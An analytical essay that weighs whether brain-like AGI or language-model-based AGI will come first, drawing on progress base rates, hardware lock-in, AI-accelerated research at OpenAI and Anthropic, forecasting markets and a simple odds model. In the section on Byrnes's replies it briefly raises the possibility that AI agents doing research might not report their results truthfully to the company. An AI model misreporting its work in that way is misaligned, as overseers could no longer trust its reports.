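AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) covers 38 measures of technological progress, from the size of ships to the power of explosives. It counts a jump as large if it at once brought at least as much progress as 100 years at the previous rate, and as robust if it clearly broke with the earlier trend. Twelve of the measures (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. The researchers picked measures that seemed likely to contain jumps, so 32% is roughly an upper limit. The average measure had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump in any year, or 2% over 20 years.

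Large jumps were rarer in measures of how well a product served its purpose. Eleven of the 16 measures of a single feature, such as building height, had a large jump, but none of the six measures of overall performance did. For example, nuclear weapons brought roughly 7,000 years' worth of progress in energy per unit of weight, but no clear jump in energy per dollar. The ratings of the best chess programs never jumped by as much as ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. The ability to do intellectual work is closer to a measure of overall performance than to a single feature, which counts against a very large jump.

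A less formal survey, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and guessed that closer study would confirm about four, or 8%. Its author suspects even 8% is too high. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also considers arguments that AGI is a special case and finds them unconvincing but not decisively wrong.

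A high-temperature superconductor discovered in 1987 raised the record temperature by as much as 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41, so a forecast based on the old trend would have badly underestimated later progress.

These base rates are evidence about how suddenly brain-like AGI would arrive, but much weaker evidence about whether it would arrive first. AlexNet, for example, displaced its rivals without a jump of even ten years' progress.

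The four takeovers are too few to fill this gap. Four in the 14 years from 2012 to 2026 is one every three and a half years. If they arrive at random at a steady rate, the chance of at least one more in the next five years is

1 − e^(−5 × 4/14) ≈ 76%

But neural translation used the same deep learning that had already taken over image recognition, and transformers and reasoning models are also deep learning. If only the arrival of deep learning was as big a change as the one Byrnes expects, the sample contains one such event, and the chance falls to 30%, with a 95% range of 1% to 86%. A new method could also take over without producing AGI. The sample is better evidence about speed, because the new method spread quickly in all four cases. But these cases were chosen for their success, so they can't show how often a promising method fails to spread.

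### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, and not because it is better than the alternatives. Unsuitable hardware held deep learning back for decades. Most of its components existed by 1989, but ordinary processors work through instructions largely in sequence and spend much of their time moving data to and from memory. Companies built special chips for neural networks in the 1990s, then abandoned them because there were too few customers to pay for new versions. In the 2000s researchers found that GPUs, designed for video game graphics, could also train networks. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

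GPUs suit neural networks because each layer multiplies its inputs by a large matrix of weights, and most of these multiplications don't depend on one another, so a chip can do thousands at once. Recurrent networks use this ability poorly. The part of Wu and colleagues' network that read the input sentence had eight layers, but only one read it in both directions, because having every layer do so would have limited them to two GPUs working in parallel. A transformer processes all the words of a training text together, which is one reason transformers replaced recurrent networks so quickly.

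Chip designers have since tuned their products to this kind of work. Hooker estimates that a new chip takes $30–80 million and two to three years to develop, and says that a design pays off only if people use it for more than three years. Designers therefore build chips for models that already have customers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that this could lead companies to neglect alternatives to transformers, such as models that write a text by gradually refining all of it at once.

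A method can suffer badly even if most of it suits the chips. Suppose that 90% of its operations run at full speed and the other 10% run 100 times more slowly. The whole program then takes

0.9 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9

times as long. If Byrnes is right that ten H100s could train a brain-like AGI, the penalty would raise that to about 110, which a start-up can still afford. It would do more harm during the research, when a team may run thousands of experiments that fail and each takes 11 times as long. Hooker points out that the brain appears to learn through local changes, without the network-wide updates that GPUs handle well, so a brain-like algorithm might well pay a penalty of this kind.

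Software and training can also protect an established method. Until the mid-1990s, AI departments expected students to learn LISP or Prolog, languages suited to logical rules. People who wanted to build neural networks had to write much of the code themselves. But existing staff do little to protect a method once another clearly outperforms it. The image-recognition teams, for example, switched within a year.

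### Borrowed money

The Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 total. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports that the companies' potential exposure is slightly more than $4 trillion once leases, purchase commitments and guarantees are included.

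The challengers have far less money. LeCun's AMI has raised about $1 billion and Silver's Ineffable Intelligence $1.1 billion, which together equal 0.7% of those bonds. Sutskever's SSI has raised more than $7 billion, but its first product may be a language model. The three have raised a total of about 3% of what the cloud companies are borrowing in one year.

Debt gives a company a reason to prefer methods that use the data centres it is paying for. But a new method that needs less compute wouldn't necessarily leave them idle. Byrnes thinks existing chips may be enough to run hundreds of millions of human-level AGIs, so the owner of a large cluster could use it to run copies. Lenders care whether the company earns enough to repay them, and have no particular reason to care which algorithm it uses.

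Debt also makes the language-model route fragile. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and notes repeated swings in what investors expect AI companies to earn. LeCun predicts a "big bubble explosion" unless AI companies raise their prices, although he is selling an alternative, as Constantin notes in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (2026). If lenders withdrew, the companies would have to build fewer data centres, and progress that depends on larger training runs would slow. Start-ups would also find it harder to raise money, but a team that needed only ten chips could carry on, and might get them more cheaply.

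### Whether a cheap method escapes lock-in

Byrnes's estimate implies a 23-day run on ten H100s, which would cost about $17,000, assuming each chip rents for $3 an hour. If he is right, the cloud companies' billions of dollars would not keep a competitor out.

Byrnes's estimate could be far too low without changing this. A company with $1 billion could spend $100 million on one training run. At the same rental price, that buys about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is 6,000 times Byrnes's estimate and six times what GPT-4 took. If the company needed 100 full-size runs before one worked, the same money would cover about $1 million for each, still enough for 60 times Byrnes's estimate. So lack of capital would keep AMI or Ineffable out only if brain-like AGI needed a very large training run or a great many expensive failures.

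The usual reply is that the leading companies would copy any promising method within months and run it on a far larger scale. Reasoning models support this, since OpenAI's rivals needed only about five months to release their own without having seen OpenAI's method. But those rivals were adding a technique to suitable networks they already had, with staff who knew how to train them. Algorithms that learn without imitating text might take longer to copy, particularly if the inventors kept them secret.

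A company may also be able to copy a method but not notice that it is worth copying. Google's own researchers invented the transformer, yet OpenAI used it to make the first hugely popular chatbot. Large companies that need five months to catch up would be in time if a new method took two years to go from obscurity to superintelligence, which is Byrnes's upper limit, but too late if it took a week, which he thinks is possible. Greenblatt expects a weaker version of the method to be running on these companies' clusters well before superintelligence, which would give them much more time.

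### Protecting the companies and protecting the method

Large clusters and good researchers would help Google or OpenAI switch to a brain-like algorithm. If either succeeded, the new algorithm would displace language models but not the company. Google made a similar switch in 2016, when it replaced its phrase-based translation system with a neural one. Users still typed in one language and read another, so they had no new product to learn. An AI company could likewise replace its language model and keep the same chat window.

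| Source of lock-in | Does it protect language models? | Does it protect the leading companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips tuned to matrix multiplication | Yes, against methods that rely on other operations | Partly, since rivals can rent the same chips |
| Trained staff | Weakly, since staff have switched methods within a year | Yes |
| Customers | Weakly, if the new method works behind the same product | Yes |
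| Borrowed capital | Only if the rival method needs very large training runs | Yes, until lenders lose confidence |
| Continuing improvement | Yes | Yes |

Continuing improvement is probably the best protection language models have. When AlexNet appeared, the older image-recognition methods had stalled, and the best of them did slightly worse in 2012 than in 2011. Language models gained about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index from 2024 to 2026, so a challenger has to overtake systems that are still getting better. Improvement doesn't guarantee protection, because recurrent networks were also improving quickly when the transformer replaced them. But the transformer could do the same job from the start. A brain-like system that learns from scratch would have to match the abilities language models have built up over years before customers had a reason to switch.

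## Whether language models will discover their own successor

As language models improve, they become harder for other approaches to overtake. But even if they fall short of AGI, they may become good enough at research to find the algorithm that reaches it. Something better would then arrive sooner than sceptics expect, even if they are right about what language models can't do.

### Byrnes's two replies

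*Foom & Doom 1* lists the claim that language models will discover their own successor among four common objections to Byrnes's view. He replies that language models will probably help find the new algorithm, but only as research tools like Google or PyTorch, a code library for building neural networks. The Riemann proof has already weakened that comparison.

He also replies that he isn't sure he cares who makes the discovery. Most safety researchers already work on the period before the discovery, which he considers the lesser problem, and he wants to prepare for the period after it. He complains that many of them agree, when asked directly, that AI algorithms might change a lot before superintelligence, but answer every other question as if the algorithms won't.

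He is right that a brain-like AGI with a badly written reward function would be dangerous whoever invented it. But how people should prepare depends on who invents it. If academics publish the algorithm, tens of thousands of groups might be able to use it. If agents at OpenAI find it, one company would have it first and a huge cluster to run it on, and outsiders might not know. People at that company would also need to trust the agents' reports of their results, so safety work on language models would matter for the next kind of AI too.

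### How much AI research AI now does

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and one in ten used more than $7,000.

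The figure of 3.1 measures running time, so it doesn't mean that research goes 3.1 times as fast. OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. The agents wrote a lot of code, monitored training runs and fixed technical problems so well that one team stopped holding help sessions for its colleagues. High-level planning made up a minimal share of their output. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

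OpenAI reported in November that agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks that take researchers two to four hours (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). They failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). OpenAI hopes to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

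Anthropic let METR study its research for 11 weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain it. The estimated speed ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier speed, depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it.

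Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share listing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July.

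### What a tenfold speedup would do to the search

Cotra estimates how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers if overall progress has doubled. Progress comes from larger training runs and from better software. Suppose each normally contributes one unit a year. If training runs keep growing at the old rate, software has to contribute three units instead of one to double the total from two to four. If software normally contributes two thirds of the total, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times.

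Researchers also need computation for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and computation matter equally, so that

speed of software progress ∝ √(labour × computation)

If computation keeps growing as before, doubling the speed takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises the estimate for tripling to about ten times, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner when they work faster. Her figure means that each researcher works as if every day lasted ten days, which is worth much more than having ten times as many researchers. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12.

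If the search for a brain-like algorithm received the same help, her formula would make it about 3.2 (√10) times as fast, shortening Byrnes's 5 to 25 years to about 1.6 to 8 years. This probably overstates the speedup, because Anthropic's researchers are improving a kind of system they already know how to build, and they can use benchmarks to check whether a change works. Epoch AI found that the three capability measures with a clear acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers. Nobody has measured a similar speedup in research without such checks.

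### Searches that have a score

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, shows what language models can do when a program can score their work. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes code to score the results. Gemini models read some of the best programs so far and propose edits. The system runs and scores each new program, keeps the promising ones and repeats the process. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs.

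It also made part of the software that trains Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, so that part must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. OpenAI has had similar success with its own chip. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reports that AI-written code ran selected parts of a model 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. Such savings are valuable, but they don't change the learning algorithm.

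Other researchers have let AI change the network's design. In *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (2025), Yixiu Liu and colleagues had agents invent variations on linear attention, a form of the transformer's attention mechanism that needs less compute. The agents wrote the code, trained small models and used the results to choose what to try next. After 1,773 experiments and 20,000 GPU-hours, the researchers counted 106 designs as better than the best existing ones, though all 106 were still designs for language models.

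A score doesn't guarantee fast progress either. METR's note *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) compared rates of discovery before and after AI might have begun to affect them. Disclosed security flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from 6 in all of 2025 to 39 by early August 2026. But none of seven records for algorithms showed a clear acceleration. In a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, only five improvements were credited to AI, and they accounted for a fairly small share of the total gain. METR found this puzzling and suggested that companies may be keeping their best discoveries secret.

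One of the seven records, the upper bound on the matrix-multiplication exponent, has since been broken by a wide margin. Six improvements between 2010 and 2024 had lowered the bound by 0.0024 in total. OpenAI's results in the autumn then lowered it by 0.12, about 50 times as much. Language models can therefore find algorithms that experts have missed for decades, at least when a proof can show that the algorithm works.

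### Choosing between ideas

Someone looking for a new kind of AI has to decide which ideas deserve months of work before any result can show whether they are right. METR's note on discovery points out that the value of most scientific work can't be measured by a single number, so other scientists have to judge it, and that the problems that do have such a number are generally the ones that are easy to check. A proposal for a new learning algorithm needs that kind of judgment, and language models still seem weak at it. In Epoch AI's tests of office work, the models had trouble picking out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people.

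Differences in judgment matter more when a project depends on many choices. In a knockout contest between 1,024 research ideas, the one right idea would have to win ten comparisons in a row. A judge who prefers the better idea 80% of the time would pick it with a probability of 0.8^10, or 11%. The probability is 0.6% for a judge who does so 60% of the time, and 0.1% for one who chooses at random.

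The weaker judge could make up for this by running the contest about 18 times and testing every winner, which language models are cheap enough to do. But testing helps only if a correct idea produces a result that somebody recognises.

### Why a better method can lose every early comparison

Byrnes expects language models to already be better at everything the early versions of a brain-like system can do. A program that keeps whatever scores highest would therefore discard those versions.

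Liu and colleagues' experiments averaged about 11 GPU-hours each. Byrnes's estimate implies that training a brain-like system would take ten chips 23 days, or 5,520 GPU-hours, so an 11-GPU-hour experiment would complete 0.2% of the training. If the full run corresponds to growing up to age 18, the experiment would test the system at the equivalent of two weeks old.

A method is also hard to find if its parts are useless on their own. Suppose a new algorithm has five unfamiliar parts, and each guess at a part has a 1% chance of being right. If each correct part raises the score, a search can find the parts one at a time in about 500 guesses, but if the score rises only when all five are right, the search needs about 10 billion.

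The obvious remedy is to change what the score measures. A brain-like system might do badly on general knowledge but well on a test of how much it learns from an hour of experience, or whether it still improves after a thousand tasks. Similarly, in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind let a program adjust a learning rule according to how well agents did after learning with it. The resulting rule beat human-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games and also worked well on games not used in the search. Although the program was not a language model and its agents learned games rather than intellectual work, it found a better learning rule by optimising a score.

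Full-length tests would also be affordable if Byrnes is right about how little computation brain-like AGI needs. A company with as many chips as OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra could train 10,000 candidates at once on ten chips each and finish in 23 days. At $3 per chip-hour, this would cost about $170 million. The less computation a brain-like AGI needs, the easier it would be for a language-model company to find one by automated search. Someone would still have to decide that the search was worth doing and choose a suitable test, and OpenAI's agents do less planning than any other kind of work.

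### Learning the algorithm from brain data

Language models could also look for the brain's algorithm in neuroscience data. Even if an early version can't yet do any useful work, researchers can score it by how well it predicts what brains do.

Castro and colleagues tried this on a small scale in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (2025). People, rats and fruit flies had made repeated choices for rewards, and a language model wrote short programs to predict each next choice. By keeping and editing the best programs, the system found some that predicted the choices better than scientists' own models. These programs describe rules for learning from reward that an engineer could copy. But learning which of a few options gives the most reward is far simpler than learning a subject or a trade.

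Language models also do well on tests of the neuroscience literature. In 2024 Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues showed neuroscientists and language models pairs of research summaries, one real and one with an altered result. The models identified the real one 81% of the time and the experts 63%. If the facts needed to explain the cortex have already been published, a model trained on the whole field's literature might combine them, which Marblestone says academics have little reason to do. However, recognising a likely result is much easier than proposing a new theory.

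Agents can also speed up the analysis. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight cases in which agents updated or sped up old scientific programs, though much of the work then shifted to checking the results. But faster software would not replace the missing experiments. If the answer depends on maps that take ten years to make, the analysis can't begin until they exist.

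### Which route would get the credit

If a language model that falls short of AGI invents a brain-like system, and that system becomes the first AGI, then brain-like AGI will have arrived first, even if the language model wrote all the code. If engineers instead build the new algorithm into a network pretrained on human text, and the resulting AGI still depends on that network, then language-model-based AGI will have arrived first.

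To discover their successor before becoming AGI themselves, language models would have to become good enough at AI research before they become good enough at everything else. This is possible, because a system could be brilliant at designing learning algorithms but unable to run a shop. But a system that could choose its own research problem, pursue it for a year and recognize when it had succeeded would already have most of what today's models lack, and would probably need little more to qualify as an AGI.

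People could fill this gap by providing the judgment. For example, a neuroscientist or a reinforcement-learning researcher could pick a promising approach and have the models work out and test the details. Byrnes could then fairly say that people made the discovery with a helpful tool, although the tool might have contributed most of the ideas.

The search would also have to succeed before the same kind of research turned language models into AGI. In 2026 that research mostly improves language models, because the companies with the best agents use them to improve their own products and can measure each gain. If language models can become AGI at all, AI-run research therefore makes them more likely to do so first. If they can't, as Byrnes believes, the research can only bring the successor closer, and his estimate of 5 to 25 years may be too long.

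## Forecasts, the odds they imply, and the signs to watch

There appears to be no forecasting question with many participants on whether a brain-like system will reach AGI before a language model does. Small betting markets cover the design of the first AGI, and surveys cover its date. The closest estimate is from Greenblatt, who in 2025 put the odds of AGI before 2035 at 65% for scaled language models and under 18% for brain-like AGI, but he is one forecaster.

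### What kind of system the first AGI will be

Traders on Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* put the chance at 51% in early February 2026 and 44% later that month. The market counts a system as a transformer if attention does more than half of the combining of information from different parts of the input. This rule doesn't separate brain-like AGI from language-model-based AGI, because a language model built mostly from state-space layers would fail it and a world model trained only on video could pass.

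Manifold's *Are Transformers “the last technology to do all of ML” (before AGI)?* has more useful options but only nine traders. They gave 7% to scaled transformers alone, 50% to breakthroughs that add to transformers, 5% to some other large pretrained network, and 38% to a paradigm shift such as JEPA. Most systems in the first three groups would probably be language-model-based AGI. A JEPA system doesn't have to work like a brain, so the 38% is not a forecast for brain-like AGI.

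In December 2025, eight traders on Manifold's question *Will the first artificial superintelligence (ASI) be a large language model (LLM)?* put the chance at 39%. In May 2026, 27 traders on another Manifold question gave a 19% chance that tweaking current language models would lead to AGI by 2030. The second figure is low partly because AGI might arrive after 2030, so it is weak evidence about which kind of AGI will come first.

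These odds are rough. Two nearly identical questions due within the year got answers 34 points apart, so a ten-point difference between two such markets means very little. In November 2025, 19 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) gave a 98% chance that transformers would still lead on 1 January 2027. In April 2026, 129 traders on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* gave 64%.

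The forecast with the largest sample is for Barnett's Metaculus question *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?*, which had a median of 95% from 267 forecasters in October 2024. That figure isn't specific to language models, because most candidate designs, including Sutton's OaK, would also count as deep learning.

### When AGI will arrive

Surveys about when AGI will arrive have better samples. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 of at least 264 AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every desk occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that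 most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. For experts, this implies about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

The date would be earlier for AGI as defined here, which only has to be as competent as a capable person. The panel may also be too cautious. Its experts expected the best model at the end of 2026 to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. METR measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos on 8 May, before the survey closed.

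*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives a much earlier date. It estimates that progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario. It forecasts when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One of its methods starts from how many times faster engineers work with AI. Kokotajlo puts this speedup at 2 in August 2026 and thinks the milestone needs 20. The speedup minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. At his estimate of five months per doubling, that is 21 months, or about May 2028.

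According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive work is November 2028. All the group's forecasts assume that nothing, such as government regulation, slows development. They also extrapolate from coding speed, company revenue and METR's time horizons, which all measure language models, so they more or less assume that the language-model route will work. Brendan Halstead comes nearest to allowing for its failure, with a 20% chance that the coding milestone will not have arrived by January 2035.

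Metaculus forecasters are in between. In March 2026, the median date among 1,800 forecasters for the first general AI system was September 2032, according to Longterm Wiki. On 4 September, another commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog gave the Metaculus median as February 2033.

At the other extreme, Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, put the chance of AGI by that year well below 0.1%. Bouchard defines AGI as matching people in reliability, creativity, handling of new problems and data efficiency. The forecast covers both routes, since Bouchard thinks language models will not scale to AGI and that any successor would take more than seven years to go from first idea to working system.

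Byrnes replied with a hypothetical prediction from 2018 that an approach found in one or two obscure papers would, within seven years, solve Mathematical Olympiad problems and attract hundreds of billions of dollars. The prediction would have sounded absurd, but it would have been correct. Bouchard answered that after those seven years language models were still not AGI, and that even optimists expected another two to seven. By that count, a new approach takes 9 to 14 years to reach AGI. This is a fair reading of the one example available, but one example can't support a probability as low as 0.1%.

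Bouchard also cites a common estimate that a brain performs 10^18 operations a second, 10,000 times what a gaming card can do. If that is right, most researchers could not run the experiments, so the disagreement with Byrnes about computation matters here too. The case against language models has held up less well. In October 2025 Bouchard did not expect agents to improve rapidly, and noted that no language model had produced a novel scientific discovery. The best score on the Remote Labor Index has since risen sixteenfold, and in November 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis whose decisive idea came from Claude.

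### Turning forecasts into odds

A forecast of AGI's date does not show which route will get there. A simple model can separate the two questions. Let q be the chance that language models never reach AGI, however long people work on them. If they can reach it, let a be the chance per year that they do, and let b be the same for the brain-like route. With both rates constant, the brain-like route wins a fair race with probability b/(a + b). If it succeeds eventually, its total chance of being first is

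q + (1 − q) · b/(a + b)

Suppose the median wait is 5 years for language models and 15 for the brain-like route. A 5-year wait ends close to the Metaculus date, and 15 is the middle of Byrnes's range of 5 to 25. A constant rate equals 0.69 divided by the median wait, so a is about 0.139 and b about 0.046, and b/(a + b) is 0.25. The table also shows the results for brain-like medians of 10 and 30 years.

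| Median wait for the brain-like route | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 40% | 67% | 93% |
| 15 years | 33% | 63% | 93% |
| 30 years | 23% | 57% | 91% |

Tripling the wait from 10 to 30 years lowers the answer by at most 17 points, while raising q from 0.1 to 0.9 adds at least 53. So the dispute is mostly about q, and the speed of neuroscience matters less. Byrnes's q is close to 1 because he expects language models to reach AGI "not soon, not ever", though he allows that he could be wrong.

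Assuming constant rates is crude. In the 15-year case, it gives the brain-like route a 9% chance of arriving within two years, which is more than Byrnes would give it. If the brain-like route can't arrive in the first five years but still has a median of 15, it wins the race only 17% of the time, and its total chance at q = 0.1 falls from 33% to 25%.

The model also leaves out every other kind of successor. Suppose a third route, neither a language model nor brain-like, has a yearly chance c. The brain-like route's chance of being first becomes

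q · b/(b + c) + (1 − q) · b/(a + b + c)

If c equals b, the answers for the 15-year case fall to 23%, 35% and 47%. Even someone who is 90% sure that language models will never reach AGI should then give slightly better than even odds that something other than a brain-like system gets there first. To reach 93%, a forecaster has to believe both that language models will fail and that whatever replaces them will work like a brain. Byrnes believes both, but Greenblatt doubts that the replacement will work like a brain.

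### When one route helps the other

The formula treats the two routes as independent, but companies can combine them. Suppose that in 40% of the cases where brain-like AGI would have come first, a company reaches AGI sooner by adding the new algorithm to a pretrained network. At q = 0.5 and a 15-year median, the chance that brain-like AGI comes first then drops from 63% to 38%. Allowing for combinations, q has to be the chance that language models fail even with the best additions anyone finds, which is lower than the chance that they fail with today's methods.

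By contrast, AI-run research would raise the chance that brain-like AGI comes first, at least if it helps that route more. If language models tripled the speed of the search for the brain's algorithm but didn't speed up their own route to AGI, the median wait would fall from 15 years to 5, and at q = 0.1 that chance would rise from 33% to 55%. If they sped up both routes equally, AGI would come sooner but the chance would stay at 33%. In practice the two speeds are linked, because language models that are better at research are also closer to AGI.

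### Five signs

Waiting for AGI is a slow way to learn about q. Someone who starts at 50%, and expects a median wait of five years if language models can reach AGI at all, should move only to 53% after a year without AGI and to 67% after five. More specific evidence could change the estimate faster. The thresholds below are judgement calls, set high enough that a clever demonstration would not meet them.

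| Sign | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | Route it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system acquires language without text pretraining | Starts untrained, hears at most 100 million words, and can discuss unfamiliar subjects | No public example | Brain-like |
| A model masters a field held out of its training data | Studies the textbooks, then passes a university exam with new problems | Not met; small models given Python examples made only shallow edits | Language models |
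| A rival method has a steeper scaling curve | Error falls twice as fast with computation, over a 1,000-fold range | No public example | Brain-like |
| Gains on long real-world projects stall | Best Remote Labor Index score rises less than 5 points in a year, from below 80%, despite more computation | The opposite: up 39 points in 13 months | Brain-like or another successor |
| Researchers and money move | Companies avoiding text pretraining raise a tenth of what the cloud companies borrow for AI | About 0.7% for AMI and Ineffable Intelligence | Brain-like or another successor |

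The most direct evidence for a brain-like algorithm would be a machine that learned language without training on text, from the roughly 100 million words a 12-year-old has heard. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that a language model trained with no grammatical language would never invent one, although children have. A group of machines would pass a harder version of this test if they invented a language in which word order changed the meaning, not just a few agreed signals, and taught it to newly started machines.

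The held-out field test generalizes Byrnes's linear algebra experiment. If a model passed with its weights fixed, Byrnes would be wrong about what notes and a context window can do. If it passed only after retraining itself on the textbooks, his broader claim that language models can't work new concepts into their own weights would be wrong. To run the test, a company would have to train a large model from scratch on filtered data, which is expensive, and nobody has published such a test at frontier scale.

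Scaling curves can reveal a better method while it is still losing. Suppose a language model's error falls as C^(−0.05), where C is training computation, and a rival's falls as C^(−0.10). At 10^20 operations the rival has twice the error. It catches up when

2 · k^(−0.05) = 1

where k is the increase in computation, so k is 2^20, or about a million. The curves cross at 10^26 operations. Researchers who tested the rival only at 10^20 would probably drop it, whereas runs at several sizes would show the difference in slope. Byrnes points out that the curves for transformers and for LSTMs, an older recurrent design, did not coincide in the 2020 scaling-law paper, and he expects the next method's curve to be different again.

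A steeper curve would favour the brain-like route over language models only if it came from a system that gets most of its ability from its own experience. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as betting that somebody will find a new architecture that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs. If that architecture also learns by predicting text, it would be a better language model.

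A stall would have to show up on long projects, because scores on short tests can keep improving even if progress on long projects has stopped. The 80% ceiling is there because scores on any test level off when few failures remain. Even the Remote Labor Index consists of separate freelance jobs. No established measure tracks one AI system through a year of work at one organisation, where a lack of lasting learning would be clearest.

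Money and careers are the weakest sign. LeCun, Silver and Sutton all now run or help run companies that are looking for an alternative, but all three doubted language models before founding these companies. It would mean more if many of the people who built the leading language models left to work on systems without text pretraining, or if OpenAI, Anthropic or Google moved a quarter of its research computing to such systems.

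### Whether the signs would come in time

Byrnes expects signs of progress toward brain-like AGI to come too late to be much use. In *Foom & Doom 1* he compares where the brain-like approach will likely stand shortly before superintelligence to where probabilistic programming stood in 2025, as an approach to AI that beats a few benchmarks, has some niche commercial uses and a few enthusiasts, and is ignored by almost everyone else. He also doubts that the developers would release an early version, because a project that needs little computing has no urgent need for revenue, and engineers preparing a product could be improving the system instead.

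Testing would not reliably close the gap. A brain-like system keeps learning, so it might fail a test and work out the answer days later.

Byrnes puts at most two years between obscurity and superintelligence, which leaves little time to react. If the gap is equally likely to be any length from 0 to 24 months, and outsiders hear of the breakthrough six months after it happens, they get no warning a quarter of the time and less than seven months on average. Byrnes therefore wants safety researchers to prepare before any sign appears. For the same reason, the absence of early brain-like systems is weak evidence against him.

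The held-out field and the stalled projects don't have this problem. Both test language models, which anyone can study now, and both bear directly on q. Governments and safety researchers who want early evidence about which kind of AGI would arrive first would learn more from a year-long trial of language models at work than from watching small companies for a breakthrough.

### What should change people's minds

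Byrnes wrote in June 2025 that people would learn whether language models scale to superintelligence "one way or the other quite soon". He should change his mind if a language model masters a held-out field or runs a growing company for a year without help. Suppose he starts with a 90% probability that language models never reach AGI (q = 0.9), and thinks one is ten times as likely to master a held-out field if they can reach AGI as if they can't. Seeing that result should lower his odds that they never will from 9 to 1 to 0.9 to 1, which makes q about 47%. With the 15-year median and only two routes to AGI, the chance that brain-like AGI comes first then falls from 93% to 61%.

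People who expect language models to reach AGI first should take a long stall just as seriously. Suppose someone starts with a 10% chance that language models can't reach AGI (q = 0.1), then sees two years of flat results on long projects despite much more computation. If that person thinks such a stall is five times as likely if language models can't reach AGI as if they can, q should rise to 36%. The chance that brain-like AGI arrives first then rises from 33% to 52%. A small system that learned to talk without any text should raise that estimate further, and there might be only months to act on the evidence.
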